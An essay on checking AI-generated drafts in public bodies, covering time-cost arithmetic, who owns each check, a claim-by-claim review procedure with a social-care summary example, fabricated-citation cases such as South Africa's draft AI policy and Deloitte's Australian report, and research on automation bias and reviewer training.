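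Checking times vary a great deal. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on research work, argues that one cannot infer them from the length of the text, because they depend on how novel the content is, what evidence is available, what the checker knows and the consequences of an error. Parker reports that some of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace study spent a few minutes checking a transcript and others spent hours. Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the study, says in the CELCIS webinar that the time saved ranged from half the time spent producing documents to two or three minutes here and there.

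### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that a generated draft saves an official 30 minutes. Checking it takes 12 minutes, and correcting any errors found takes 5 on average. There is also a 3% chance that a serious error goes unnoticed in the check and later takes 300 minutes to fix, which adds an expected 9 minutes.

$$30 - 12 - 5 - (0.03 \times 300) = 4$$

The gain is 4 minutes a draft, and a modest change in any one figure turns it into a loss.

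| Quantity | Assumed value | Gain disappears at | Example of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the draft saves | 30 minutes | 26 minutes | 25 minutes: loss of 1 minute |
| Checking time | 12 minutes | 16 minutes | 20 minutes: loss of 4 minutes |
| Expected rework | 5 minutes | 9 minutes | 10 minutes: loss of 1 minute |
| Chance that a serious error escapes | 3% | 4.3% | 5%: loss of 2 minutes |
| Cost of an escaped error | 300 minutes | 433 minutes | 600 minutes: loss of 5 minutes |

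Staff would probably not notice such a loss. Of 100 drafts, 97 save 13 minutes each and three lose 287 minutes each. Someone looking at an ordinary week will see a comfortable saving, especially if the three bad drafts cause trouble months later in another department.

When an AI tool saves some staff time, the work of checking its output often falls to others. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back* gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting, but whose output then takes an experienced colleague fifteen minutes to check. The drafting team's figures improve, while the organisation loses five minutes overall.

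The same arithmetic can show whether another check is worthwhile. Suppose a second reader spends five minutes on each draft and cuts the chance of an escaped error from 3% to 1%. That avoids an expected six minutes of harm per draft, so the second reader is just worth having. US courts use similar reasoning in the Learned Hand formula, which Harvard JOLT Digest applies to the oversight of AI. Under the formula, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

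A fair comparison would also count the errors that officials make without the tool. If 1% of their own drafts led to an equally serious error, the tool would account for only two of the three percentage points, and the gain would rise to 7 minutes. Parker accepts that transcription tools, used responsibly, might produce records as good as or better than an overstretched social worker's own notes.

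Legal commentators are more pessimistic. Above the Law reports on a study of the "verification-value paradox", the idea that more important documents need more checking, so AI's net value in legal practice will often be negligible. The calculation supports part of this, because an important document takes longer to check and an error in it does more harm. But AI can also save a lot of time. Morgan says staff in the Dumfries and Galloway pilot saved up to nine hours a week on administration. Morgan is an official who championed the tool, but the account suggests that the paradox doesn't always hold.

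Having a second AI model do the check would cut the 12 minutes, but researchers cited by MIT Sloan call this a "tempting shortcut" because two systems that share assumptions can reinforce each other's errors.

Saved time cannot make up for some harms, such as a child's removal from home because of a false statement. A public body should therefore settle the questions about harm first and use the time calculation only to decide whether a permitted use is worthwhile.

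### How checks disappear in practice

A check allotted 12 minutes in the business case may get only two on a Friday afternoon. Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* explains how this happens. It comes from the Cabinet Office team that built Assist, a generative AI tool for UK government communicators. Its scenarios are thought experiments, so they illustrate how checks fail but not how often.

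In one example, an analyst called Nithya has to produce an urgent briefing on a policy she barely knows. She pastes in generated text and looks for obvious errors, but has no time to compare it with official sources. Colleagues cite the briefing before anyone discovers that it is wrong. Even an excellent checking rule might not have prevented this, because the deadline left no time to follow it.

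Unclear responsibility undermines oversight in the case of Sarah, a manager who uses an AI tool to score job applications. Managers like her must check the scores before shortlisting, but training is optional. The tool gives a short rationale with each score, and Sarah changes nothing because both sound plausible. She assumes that her employer would not provide an unreliable tool, while her employer assumes that she will catch its mistakes.

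In one scenario, Robert heads a team under pressure to reduce its budget, and he cuts posts because he expects AI to do the work. The remaining staff must manage the AI tools as well as the work that still needs people, and they do not feel safe telling him that the plan is failing. This is the most worrying of the scenarios because the cuts remove the people who would review the AI's outputs.

There is some empirical evidence of the same pressures. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of software hackathons, participants preferred to review AI output in small pieces but accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny when time ran short. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026) describes staff who generate reports in fields they don't know and send them to experts for "sanity checks", which makes the experts a bottleneck. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating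 unnecessary extra work* reports research by Lockey and Gillespie (2025) in which 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

Government Communications concludes that a reviewer needs relevant expertise, adequate time and the authority to challenge an output or the way colleagues use the tool. A public body can check for all three before it approves a use. A team that produces 40 case summaries a week, each taking 12 minutes to check, needs eight hours a week for checking. If its rota allows only two, the team can't claim to check every summary. Time saved by the tool should go to checking first. One team leader in the Ada Lovelace study suggested that employers might eventually respond to the savings with larger caseloads, which would use up the time needed for review.

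### Who should own each check

Making the user responsible for everything is simple, and it is roughly what has happened in social work. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that social workers could face professional or legal repercussions for errors in generated notes, and that employers and policymakers are not fully mitigating the risks. It is reasonable to hold a social worker responsible for whether a note matches the meeting, but not for the choice of tool or the size of her caseload.

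Ownership should therefore follow the power to change things, and each check needs a named person with a deputy:

| Task | Owner | Power the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing how to check each use | Senior official who runs the service | To narrow or stop the use |
| Providing time for checks | Team manager | To reduce caseloads or use of the tool |
| Checking a briefing | Official who signs it | To delay it or ask an expert |
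| Checking a case summary | Social worker who attended the meeting | To discard it and write their own |
| Sampling chatbot answers | Reviewer outside the team that runs the chatbot | To report directly to the senior official |
| Keeping the chatbot off high-harm topics | Policy lead for each topic | To withdraw a topic the same day |

The senior official should ask the five questions again whenever the supplier changes the model, the volume grows or staff start using the text for something new. The Assist team's routine is a workable way to spot such changes. The team gave each member one category of risk to watch and meets every fortnight solely to discuss what they have found.

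## Checking a document before it is used

A named reviewer with enough time still needs a method. Properly checking a generated draft consists mostly of comparing its claims with other documents. Many people instead read the draft from top to bottom, fix whatever looks odd and pass it on, which catches clumsy sentences but few false ones.

### The procedure

1. Read the source before the draft, and list the points that a reader could not do without. Someone who starts with the draft tends to search the file only for what the draft mentions.
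2. Split the draft into claims small enough to be right or wrong on their own. "She fell twice and now uses a frame" is two claims. Find the passage in the source that supports each one, and query any claim that has none.
3. Open every reference. Check that the work exists, that the author, title and date match, and that the cited page supports the sentence.
4. Compare every figure, date, name and quotation with the source, including what the figure or date refers to.
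5. Look up every rule on the official page, and note when it took effect and where it applies.
6. Go back to the list from step 1 and look for each point in the draft. Add what is missing or write down why it can stay out.
7. Record the version checked, who checked which claims against which sources, what they changed and what they could not confirm.

A policy briefing often has no single source. In that case the reviewer can do step 1 by reading one or two trusted documents on the subject and listing what the minister or manager needs to know.

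The record of a check should include enough detail for a colleague to repeat it, so a signature beside the word "reviewed" is not enough. It should also name the exact version checked, because any later edit can introduce errors, even one that seems to change only the formatting.

### A worked example

Suppose a social care file has these three entries:

> 3 March, phone call. Mrs Doyle, 81, lives alone. She has fallen twice since Christmas. Her daughter lives nearby.  
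> 10 March, home visit. Mrs Doyle left a pan on the heat overnight and is now afraid to use the cooker.  
> 12 March. The occupational therapist ordered a grab rail for the bathroom. Fitting is due on 21 March.

An AI tool produces this summary:

> Mrs Doyle, 81, lives alone and has fallen twice since Christmas. Her daughter, who lives nearby, does her shopping. A fitter will install a grab rail in the bathroom on 12 March.

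| Error | Step that finds it | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| The daughter does the shopping | Step 2, matching claims to the source | The file says where the daughter lives, but no entry mentions shopping |
| The fitting is on 12 March | Step 4, comparing dates | 12 March is the date of the order, and the fitting is due on 21 March |
| Nothing about the cooker | Step 6, returning to the list | The pan is on the reviewer's list but not in the summary |

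The summary reads well. If the council believes the plausible but false claim that a daughter who lives nearby does the shopping, Mrs Doyle may not get help she needs. A reviewer who only searched the file for "12 March" would find it and might mark the wrong date as correct. Leaving out the pan incident is probably the most dangerous of the three errors, because a pan left on the heat could start a fire.

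### Why plausibility is a poor test

Language models produce likely text, so an invented reference tends to look like a real one. A report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford called *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, with a publisher, a year and page numbers. A journalist wrote in an enquiry that Crawford had confirmed that the book does not exist. The enquiry is in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025), a set of letters and emails disclosed under freedom of information law. A reviewer who knew Crawford's work might have found the title more convincing than a stranger would, because she did write a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*.

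Asking the same model to confirm its answer is quick, and some experts recommend it. In *‘Cognitive surrender’ fuels AI hallucinations* (Malinga, 2026), Willy Seyama, who is developing a commercial tool for verifying AI content, advises users to have the AI review and challenge its own output. He also tells them to check important claims against several credible sources, which is much better advice. Without access to outside documents, a model asked whether a book exists can rely only on the patterns that produced the title. Asking again can expose some guesses, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. But a model may repeat the same mistake, so getting the same answer again is weak evidence that it is correct.

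Some invented figures show how weak. Suppose 100 of 1,000 references are false, and the model confirms 95% of the genuine ones and 60% of the false ones. It then confirms 855 genuine references and 60 false ones:

$$\frac{60}{855 + 60} \approx 6.6\%$$

The share of false references has fallen only from 10% to 6.6%, but the reviewer probably feels much safer. A better model would confirm fewer false references, but the reviewer cannot know how many it confirmed without opening them. If the tool can search the web, it may save time by finding the page, which the reviewer should then read.

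### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. At least six of the 67 references in the 86-page draft were fictitious. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, the organisation Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems with the draft. News24 reported the false references the next day. His department first said it was reviewing "minor referencing discrepancies", according to The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*.

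Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. In a statement in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. iAfrica reported that he told Parliament his department learned of the problem from the press.

It is less certain how the fictitious references got into the document. Two officials admitted using ChatGPT to edit it without disclosing this. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, also pointed to a Chilean document that staff had translated from Spanish, though she would not confirm that the references came from it. Malatsi put much of the blame on the failure to disclose AI use. But if the references came from the Chilean document, disclosing the use of ChatGPT would not necessarily have kept them out.

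Opening the references would have worked in either case. At five minutes each, checking all 67 would have taken less than six hours. According to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026), Malatsi said in September that feedback on the policy had been "very, very robust" from the first draft. He also conceded the point in the headline of *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026). Reviewers can evidently debate a policy's content at length without opening its sources.

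The department suspended the two officials and appointed an unpaid panel of seven experts to review the policy and authenticate its references. ITWeb reported that a notice of 12 June made the withdrawal official. The department first planned to publish a new draft in January 2027, but the public will not see one before March, according to *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026). Skipping six hours of checking will have delayed the policy by at least eleven months.

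Days after Malatsi's withdrawal, News24 found a worse case in a Cabinet-approved white paper on citizenship and immigration. Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (2026) reports that News24 identified hallucinations in 102 of the paper's 148 references. The Department of Home Affairs said in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* that someone seemed to have generated the list and attached it afterwards, because the text does not cite the works on it. A reviewer could have noticed this by trying to match a few entries to the text.

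Home Affairs withdrew the white paper's reference list but kept the paper, arguing that the errors did not affect its content. That is plausible if nobody used the list to write the paper, but the paper now has no list of the evidence behind it. The department hired one law firm to run the disciplinary process and another to review every policy document produced since 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It also promised AI checks and declarations before future approvals.

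### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Deloitte's report was about the IT system that automates penalties for Australian welfare recipients. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the report in December 2024 for about A$440,000, and the final version was dated 4 July 2025. An academic who works on welfare noticed the errors and told the *Australian Financial Review*, and a journalist there contacted the department on 22 August.

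The report cited the nonexistent Crawford book on five pages. It also attributed a second invented book to her and cited an article by Carolyn Adams that does not appear to exist. The original version also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, according to CFO Dive.

Another false citation was harder to catch. Terry Carney did publish an article in the journal issue that Deloitte cited, but under a different title. According to the journalist's enquiry, Deloitte had used the citation to justify principles for modular software, whereas Carney argues in the article against excessive conditions on welfare. A reviewer who only confirmed that Carney had written for that issue would have accepted the citation.

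Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to Australia's Department of Finance. Its staff had finished the review and were preparing the report for publication when they used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, staff supplied the full source list and a style guide. They had been trained to check outputs against source materials, and their check corrected some errors but missed others. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised more bluntly to the employment department, admitting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

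Comparing the citations before and after formatting would have helped most. Word processors can mark every difference between two versions of a document, and a changed book title would have stood out among the edits to commas and italics. The reviewer would still have had to open the cited works to find citations that were wrong from the start.

The department had agreed to AI for analysing computer code, but the letter to the Department of Finance also disclosed its use for the two publishing tasks. Deputy secretary Tania Rishniw objected that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling her department that AI had caused them. She demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and a department spokesperson later confirmed a refund of just over A$97,000. The news site Rest of World, which collected five cases of AI errors in official documents in mid-2026, gives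 the refund as $290,000. This is probably a mix-up with the whole contract price, which is roughly that amount in US dollars, and checking the figure against the letters would have caught it.

According to Region, a corrected report that removed more than a dozen of the errors appeared on 3 October. Deloitte said the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected. This may well be true of the code analysis, which did not depend on law journals, but Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the review that reached this conclusion.

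### Other official documents

The remaining cases in Rest of World's collection come from the US, Canada and the EU. Rest of World describes two reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as riddled with hallucinated sources. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from Stanford's security research centre CISAC, more cautiously calls the references "AI-generated or otherwise erroneous". Some of them may therefore be ordinary mistakes.

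| Document | What was wrong | Who reported it | Missing check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, May 2025 | Nonexistent studies, wrong authors and journals, and wrong conclusions from real studies | The *Washington Post* found traces of ChatGPT in some links | Opening the studies and reading their findings | The White House blamed "formatting issues" and posted a corrected report within hours |
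| Deloitte's 526-page health report for Newfoundland and Labrador | False citations | *The Independent*, in November 2025 | Opening the citations on delivery | Deloitte corrected them, and the province now requires bidders to disclose all intended uses of AI |
| Two ENISA threat reports, 2025 | 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in one report | Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule in Germany | Opening the links | ENISA admitted the errors and issued a revision that corrected some links |

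Outsiders exposed the errors in all seven documents, but that doesn't show that internal review usually fails, because errors that staff catch before publication don't make the news. Seyama has counted 59 prominent hallucination cases worldwide and believes there are many more, but nobody knows how many documents staff checked successfully.

A reviewer should open every reference, because a spot check can reveal bad references but can't rule them out. Someone who opened ten of the 67 references in South Africa's AI policy at random would have had a 64% chance of finding at least one of the six fictitious ones. For the ENISA report, the chance would have been only 42%. In the immigration white paper, opening three references would have given a 97% chance of finding a bad one.

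Several of these bodies responded by requiring people to declare their use of AI. A declaration helps reviewers decide what to check most closely, and one might have drawn attention to Deloitte's formatting job. But declarations depend on authors knowing and admitting what they used, so reviewers should open the references whether or not anyone has declared AI use.

### Notes of conversations

When an AI tool writes up a home visit, there may be no document to compare its note with. If the council keeps the recording, a reviewer can listen to it. Otherwise the only evidence is the memory of the people who were there. A manager who reads the note later can spot a contradiction or a loaded phrase, but cannot tell from the note that a client said the opposite of what it records.

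A highly accurate transcript can still contain serious errors. In a pilot of the tool Magic Notes at Kingston Council in London, transcripts were more than 96% accurate against a target of 85%, according to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*. If that means 96 of every 100 words were correct, the transcript of an hour's conversation of 9,000 words would contain 360 wrong words. Most would be harmless, but a lost "not" could reverse a statement about self-harm. The tool may also make new mistakes when it summarises an accurate transcript.

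The client was also present and may catch errors that the professional misses. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England warned in August 2026 that AI tools for transcribing medical consultations were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Guillaud (2026), relaying a *Guardian* report in *La transcription automatique en ses limites*, writes that patients often spotted the errors themselves. Guillaud also cites Charlotte Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University, who says errors are more likely when several people take part, when the patient's history is complex or when the patient speaks little English. All three conditions are common on social work visits.

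Omissions are also a risk. Researchers cited in the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* (2026) warn that these tools can lose the patient's own story. A note might record "reduced mobility" when the woman had said that she no longer goes to church because she is ashamed of her walking frame. The note would be true, but the next social worker would not learn what mattered to her.

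The procedure for documents therefore needs some changes:

1. Straight after the meeting, and before opening the draft, the worker writes down the main points, including anything the client said about risk or about what they want.
2. The worker reads the draft the same day and compares it with those points.
3. The worker checks who said what, every "not", and all names, medicines, doses and dates, using the recording if there is one.
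4. The worker separates what people said from what the tool inferred. "She cried when she mentioned her son" should not become "she is depressed".
5. The client reads the important passages or hears them read aloud, with an interpreter if necessary, and the worker records any disagreement.
6. The council keeps the recording at least until the worker has approved the note, if its data protection rules allow.

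Reading the note back may be unsafe, such as when an abusive partner is in the room. The worker should then leave step 5 for a private conversation.

Official guidance in England asks for less than this. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) says that a member of care staff must check that any care plan written with AI is accurate. It also warns that there is little evidence so far that generative AI can create truly personalised plans. This wording would allow someone who has never met the resident to do the review. A care provider would do better to give the job to whoever carried out the assessment. The government's own tool for councils also relies on staff review, drafting case notes for officers to check and edit, according to MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026).

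Parker writes that it is unclear how much oversight AI outputs need and how well the current approach is working. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers between spring and autumn 2025 (CASCAIDr, 2026), so its study may not reflect the newest tools. The study found that councils' evaluations focus on efficiency rather than on the effect on people who receive care, according to Local Government Lawyer. A council may therefore know how many hours a tool saves but not how many false statements have entered its files.

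The latest government figures have the same gap. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) announced national guidance for children's and adult social care on 20 November 2026, with principles on accountability and professional oversight. It reports that a pilot in Swindon cut the time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, but it gives no error rate and does not specify whether the 1.5 hours include checking. If they don't, adding half an hour to compare the write-up with the worker's notes and read it back to the client would bring the total to 2 hours, still 2 hours less than before.

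## Training staff and knowing what reviewers miss

A reviewer can have the source, enough time and a sound procedure and still approve a false sentence. Deloitte had trained its staff to check outputs against source materials, but they missed citations to books that did not exist. A public body that relies on human review needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch and how to raise that share.

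### How people miss AI errors

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Reviewers of generated text can make both. A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving the claim that Mrs Doyle's daughter does her shopping, despite evidence that she doesn't. If the reviewer doesn't ask about the cooker because the summary doesn't mention it, that is an error of omission.

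*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested whether training protects people from automation bias. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

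Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice on three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed advice affected only those three cases, it lowered scores on them by about 28 points.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone. It also doesn't show what effect the course had, because everyone took it. But 20 hours of training did not prevent these physicians from being misled.

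Citations can make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

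Most of those 23 mistakes happened when a source seemed to support the assistant's wrong answer. When physicians were right at first and the assistant was wrong, those who saw no source supporting the wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, a wrong claim may be more misleading when a source seems to support it than when it has no source.

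Knowing the subject helps reviewers resist wrong AI advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, describes a study in which Orson Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, with an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. With fluent explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. An official checking a briefing on an unfamiliar subject is in roughly the same position as the laypeople.

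Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

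These are all medical experiments, and diagnosing a patient differs from checking a letter. The best evidence on office work is a survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, which collected 936 examples from 319 people of how they used generative AI at work. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on the survey's scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Confidence in one's own ability to do the task was associated with higher odds.

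The answers are self-reported, and a correlation can't show that confidence caused people to check less. Some of the confidence may also have been justified, since a good tool needs little supervision when it fixes grammar. The reasons people gave are more useful to a manager. Among the participants, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the tool, 58 mentioned difficulty judging its answers, and 44 mentioned lack of time. Fifty-five thought the task was trivial, and one example was summarising meeting minutes, which may be the official record in a public body.

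### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, some relied on officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some demanded "meaningful" oversight. He argues that they all assume people can provide oversight that the evidence suggests they can't.

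According to Green, people judge algorithms poorly, rejecting good advice and accepting bad. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more. Green traces the difficulty to an old problem in automation, where an agency buys a system because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than doing the original task.

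Green argues that ineffective oversight does harm, because it makes a flawed tool look safe and shifts blame to the people who operate it. Detroit police, for example, wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible for putting such a system into use.

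*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the worry that oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems, but argues that the debate has neglected when oversight is effective. *The People Factor* (2025), from the UK Government Communications team behind the Assist tool, similarly accepts that human oversight can work under the right conditions, but says there is little guidance on how to train, support and empower the people who do it.

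The newer experiments support this conditional view more than the blanket claim that people can't oversee AI. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians corrected almost five times as many answers as they spoiled, and when they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 65% of the time. That is a poor safeguard if a wrong answer could kill someone, but it is much better than none. Green himself mentions a child welfare screening tool whose errors staff often managed to override.

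Checking text can also be easier than the tasks Green had in mind. A social worker who reads that Mrs Doyle fell twice can check the file, whereas a judge who sees a risk score can't look up whether the defendant will commit another crime. This advantage is lost when no source exists, as with the note of an unrecorded visit, or when the reviewer judges by plausibility without opening the source, which is much the same job as the London police were doing.

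Green's argument about legitimacy has held up better. Under OPM's hiring advice, human review can replace testing and monitoring. Social workers in England may have to answer for the errors of software their employers chose.

Green instead proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not proceed without approval. Green doesn't propose public consultation on every drafting assistant, which would be excessive, but his demand for evidence is reasonable even for modest tools. If a risk assessment relies on staff to catch errors, someone should have tested whether they do.

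### What public workers know about the rules

Many public workers use generative AI with little help from their employers. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries. They ran the survey in March 2025, though the paper appeared in November 2026, and found that 68% had used generative AI at work. In the EU sample, 65% had used it, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI.

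More than half of all respondents, and 65% of those in the UK, said there was not enough guidance. Only 8% of UK respondents knew of the Generative AI Framework for HM Government, which had been out for over a year. About a quarter of EU respondents knew of the AI Act, and nearly half of South African respondents knew of their national policy framework. Frontline workers used generative AI slightly more than their colleagues but knew less about the guidelines.

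These figures need some care because the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and the researchers did not weight the answers to match each country's workforce. Some respondents probably claimed knowledge they didn't have, since 9% of American respondents said they knew the UK framework, a slightly higher share than among UK respondents. But only 21% of the UK respondents worked in central government, and a teacher, for example, has little reason to read a framework written for ministries.

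Esnaashari and colleagues recommend spreading guidance through supervisors, including it in induction and attaching it to the tools. This would help staff find the rules, but they would still need practice to learn to spot errors.

### What training should contain

Training should start with how the particular tool fails, because a general warning that AI "can hallucinate" is hard to apply. A housing team learns more from three wrong answers from its own chatbot, such as one that gave a tenant in Wales the rules for England. At least one of the answers should cite a real document that doesn't support its claim. The trainer needs new examples whenever the supplier changes the model, because staff trained on the old model's mistakes may miss new ones.

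Most of the session should be practice on real outputs with known errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes training on "known-wrong cases" among its conditions for competent oversight. Participants could get eight summaries of closed, anonymised cases along with the source files, mark whatever they would change, and then see the answers. They need the answers straight away because, in ordinary work, a reviewer who misses a false statement in a case file usually never finds out.

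Some of the eight summaries should be correct, because if every exercise contains an error, people learn to object every time. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that efforts to counter automation bias can lead overseers to discount good outputs too, which would waste much of the tool's value. It adds that overcorrecting may still suit the purpose of oversight better than undercorrecting, which is probably true for a child protection file but not for an agenda.

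Participants in training exercises should use the organisation's actual checking procedure, within the time they would have at work. The trainer can then spot habits such as opening the summary before the file and correct them on the spot. These habits are harder to infer later from an approved document.

Staff also need a list of specific tasks for which they should not use the tool, such as recording a child protection conference or answering questions about eviction. A good general rule is not to generate text that neither you nor an available colleague could check. Beginners find this rule hard to apply because they have to notice what they don't know. The exercises should therefore include at least one subject outside the participants' field, where the right response is to ask someone else.

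Finally, trainees need to know that they may reject an output they doubt, whom to tell, and that nobody will hold the delay against them. But according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, where no written rule has been broken, a reviewer should raise a concern with the person whose decision it is instead of blocking the work.

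The research so far gives little reason for confidence in such training. According to Green, studies from before generative AI found that training reduced some aspects of automation bias but did not eliminate it, and that the bias persisted even when people had explicit instructions to verify. The Pakistani physicians' results are consistent with this. A trial that randomly assigned officials to practise on known errors, and later measured what they caught, would be cheap and very useful.

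### Two training programmes

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an official in Brazil's Federal District, makes a much stronger claim for training. In *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), he describes a 20-hour course that he designed and taught at the district's School of Government. Its five classes covered AI's uses, writing prompts, the main platforms, limitations and risks, and applications in public service. Staff learned which part of a document the AI could prepare, which part they had to write, and where human review was mandatory. They used free versions of commercial tools, and the method was designed to keep confidential case data out of them.

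He reports results from two internal control units. At the health department, the average time to process a case fell by 18.2% in 2024, from 17.9 days to about 14.7. At the economic development department, it fell by 50% in 2025, and output of technical reports rose by 85%.

The times come from the government's official record system, so outsiders can verify that the improvement took place. But neither case had a control group, so the figures can't separate the course's effect from that of other changes. The health department's advisory office was created in October 2023, just before the year of improvement, and Gomes took charge of it. Staff also got custom AI assistants loaded with the relevant rules. The 2023 baseline included an emergency in which staff worked through holidays to clear a batch of cases close to their legal deadline. The new office, its manager, the AI assistants and a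 calmer year could each have shortened processing times.

Gomes discloses that he designed the method, taught the course, managed both units and signed the report behind the first case. His superior signed the second report. A second success in a different department makes coincidence less likely, but both units had the same enthusiastic manager. A government that wanted firmer evidence could give ten units the same software, train five in January and five in July, and compare the two groups before July.

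Nobody measured how many errors reviewers caught in either case. According to the health department's report, nobody reported any AI-related problems, which could mean that there were none or that nobody noticed them. The economic development department put every AI-assisted draft through a three-step review. Producing 85% more reports gives reviewers much more to read, so the reviews may have become more hurried, which is worth checking.

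The UK figures in *The People Factor* also don't show whether training made people better at finding mistakes. Government Communications reports that changes to the rollout of Assist raised completion of AI training by 180%, that 70% of government communicators had completed it by May 2025, and that users' confidence in using AI at work improved by 23%.

The rise in confidence could even be a bad sign. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, people who were confident in their own abilities reported more critical thinking, and people who were confident in the AI reported less. A question about "confidence using AI" can measure either kind of confidence, so a training team should ask about the two separately or, better still, test people.

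Government Communications is more persuasive on why training alone is not enough. As in its toolkit on hidden risks, it stresses expertise, time and the freedom to object, and warns against assuming that one-off training will remove the barriers to using a tool well. Its advice to keep mandatory training short probably helps more people finish the course, but leaves little time for practice. A public body could give everyone a short introduction and reserve the exercises for people who approve documents.

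### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A public body can measure what its reviewers miss by giving them outputs that contain errors it has put there. The test takes some preparation:

1. Collect real outputs from closed cases, with their sources, and remove personal details.
2. Have two people who know the subject correct every error they can find. Otherwise a reviewer who spots a genuine mistake will appear to have raised a false alarm.
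3. Plant errors like those the tool actually makes, including plausible ones, and leave some outputs clean.
4. Give reviewers their usual instructions and the time they would normally have.
5. Count the planted errors they catch and the true statements they wrongly flag.

Nobody should plant errors in live files, where one might affect a real decision. Staff should know that tests take place, and managers should use the results to improve the checks. If people fear punishment for a low score, they will flag everything on test days.

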